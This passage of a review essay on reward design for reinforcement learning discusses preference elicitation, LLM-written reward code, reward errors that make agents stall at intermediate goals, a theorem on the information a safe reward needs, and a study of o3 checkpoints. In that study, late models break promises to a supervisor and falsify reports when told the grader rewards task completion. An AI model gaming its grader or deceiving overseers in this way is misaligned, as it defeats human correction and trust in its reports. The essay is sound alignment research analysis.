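The last step finds the weights by asking the designer to choose between pairs of invented trips. Each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms in the reward and κ is n times the initial range divided by the allowed error. With five terms, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, κ is 500 and n log₂ κ is about 45. The actual number is a constant multiple of this, but it should be far below the 140,000 lottery questions that Bowling and colleagues' algorithm requires for 10,000 transitions.

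The saving depends on assuming that the reward is linear. A 60-minute delay must be exactly twice as bad as a 30-minute one, so the designer can't be especially averse to long delays unless the list of outcomes already includes a separate term for them. Shi and Knox also guarantee that the answers will never conflict, because each question splits the weights that are still possible and either answer leaves some of them. Even a designer who answered at random would get a reward with no conflicts, so the guarantee doesn't show that the designer is consistent. Repeating some questions would reveal inconsistent answers. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so whether non-experts can follow the process remains untested.

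### Reward code written by a language model

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. Earlier systems rewrote the whole reward in each round and often lost parts that worked. MLREF keeps a pool of small modules, each for one aspect of the task, and builds the reward as a weighted sum of selected modules.

In each round, the language model proposes three versions of the pool, and the system trains a robot on a reward from each. It keeps the best modules from the versions that perform well, or returns to the old pool if all three do much worse than the best so far. Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely its reward tracked the robot's performance during training.

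Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with two earlier systems, EUREKA and RF-Agent, on 17 tasks, giving each system about 80 training runs per task. On average, MLREF scored 25.2% higher than the better of the two on seven locomotion tasks and 6.6% higher on ten manipulation tasks. It had the best score on only four of the seven and two of the ten. Its lead in manipulation came from those two tasks, stacking blocks and lifting an object. On the other eight, EUREKA's average was higher, at 0.74 against 0.73.

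Someone has to write a performance score for every robot MLREF trains. That score already defines the goal, so MLREF finds a reward that is easier to learn from, which helps much more with training than with defining the goal. The search also automates trial and error, which Knox and colleagues criticise because it can produce a reward that suits only one learning algorithm or length of training. Liu and colleagues partly tested for this problem by training robots on the final rewards for 20,000 epochs, compared with 3,000 during the search.

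### When a small error matters

Some errors in a reward slow learning down but don't change which model is best. Suppose a program that checks answers gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whatever the answer. A model that is right with probability p then earns 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p on average, which still increases with p. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. Errors that favour particular wrong answers are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce those answers.

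*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies a systematic error that arises when a reward includes the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. Its example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can choose to stay or try for the goal, which then returns it to the common state.

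Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. The best policy always keeps moving and earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn only 1.03. The agent therefore stays forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Even a mistaken reward of 1 for the intermediate state would cause this.

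This error can come from human feedback. People often prefer one step to another because it leads somewhere better, even if neither brings an immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps this way and the algorithm assumes they are judging immediate reward, then with unlimited data it learns each state's value instead of its reward. The learned reward gives a bonus for reaching a promising state, without the later penalties that cancel such bonuses in potential-based shaping.

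An earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge produced a similar result. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but when trained on a learned reward, it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about small errors only for the three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever an agent can easily stay at a step on the way to the goal and can rarely revisit the goal itself.

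### How much must a designer say?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers ask how much information a safe reward must contain. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The designer writes this reward without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Rewards for different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others.

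The agent chooses the outcome with the highest reward among those it can reach. Since the designer can't predict which outcomes these will be, the reward has to identify safe outcomes for a huge number of possible situations. In the simplest version of the model, the designer must supply at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information. Here p is the chance that the agent can reach any particular outcome, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, and v is how often the designer wants a safe result.

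If q is 1% and v is one half, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

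The independence assumption is the theorem's main weakness, because human feedback is useful only if a judgement about one case helps with similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the number of groups could still be enormous. But they still assume that the groups are independent, and leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem gives a reason to worry about very capable agents with fixed objectives, but it doesn't show that current training methods will lead to catastrophe.

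A less capable agent avoids the problem in this model because random behaviour is assumed to be harmless. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little information about the true reward can be useful if the agent optimises weakly enough. Language model developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

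### Siding with the grader

Even a perfect reward can't fully determine what an agent learns to pursue. Suppose one model tries to help its users, and another tries to get high scores from an automated grader. If the grader always rewards what users want, both models behave identically and receive the same reward, so training can't favour the first over the second. They may behave differently later, when the grader is absent or scores work incorrectly.

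*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this difference in versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents had to mention both parties because a model told only about the grader might infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

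In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test in which models could falsify reports showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

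This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. For example, both early copies broke their promise much less often than the model did before reading the documents, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient.

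### Richer objectives, or a better statement of the goal?

Designers can respond to the limits of reward by using richer objectives, and they already add vetoes and rule-based checks to their rewards. Some extensions take little extra computation, such as a reward machine with three states or the running total in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Limits on average harm matter most for an agent that runs millions of times, because a reward that scores each run separately can't limit the rate of rare failures.

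The other response is that these limits matter little compared with the difficulty of stating the goal. The driving rewards support this view, because their designers could have fixed the worst errors without a richer formalism. So does the example with three states, where an ordinary Markov reward can represent the goal but a small mistake in that reward ruins the result. In the theorem about catastrophe, an outcome can be a record of everything the agent observes, so letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't reduce the information the designer must supply. Richer objectives also have more weights and thresholds to get wrong, and they don't stop a model from learning to please its grader.

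I find the second response a more convincing explanation of why current objectives fail. But a designer who can say exactly what is missing, such as a record of whether the bell has rung, should add it, because choosing the reward values carefully can't make up for its absence.

Both responses assume that the designer settles the objective before the agent starts learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it as the agent works. The designer would correct the agent's behaviour as it appears, and the agent would ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Alice would then not need to form an opinion in advance about every history the robot might produce. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, and they leave open when such updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
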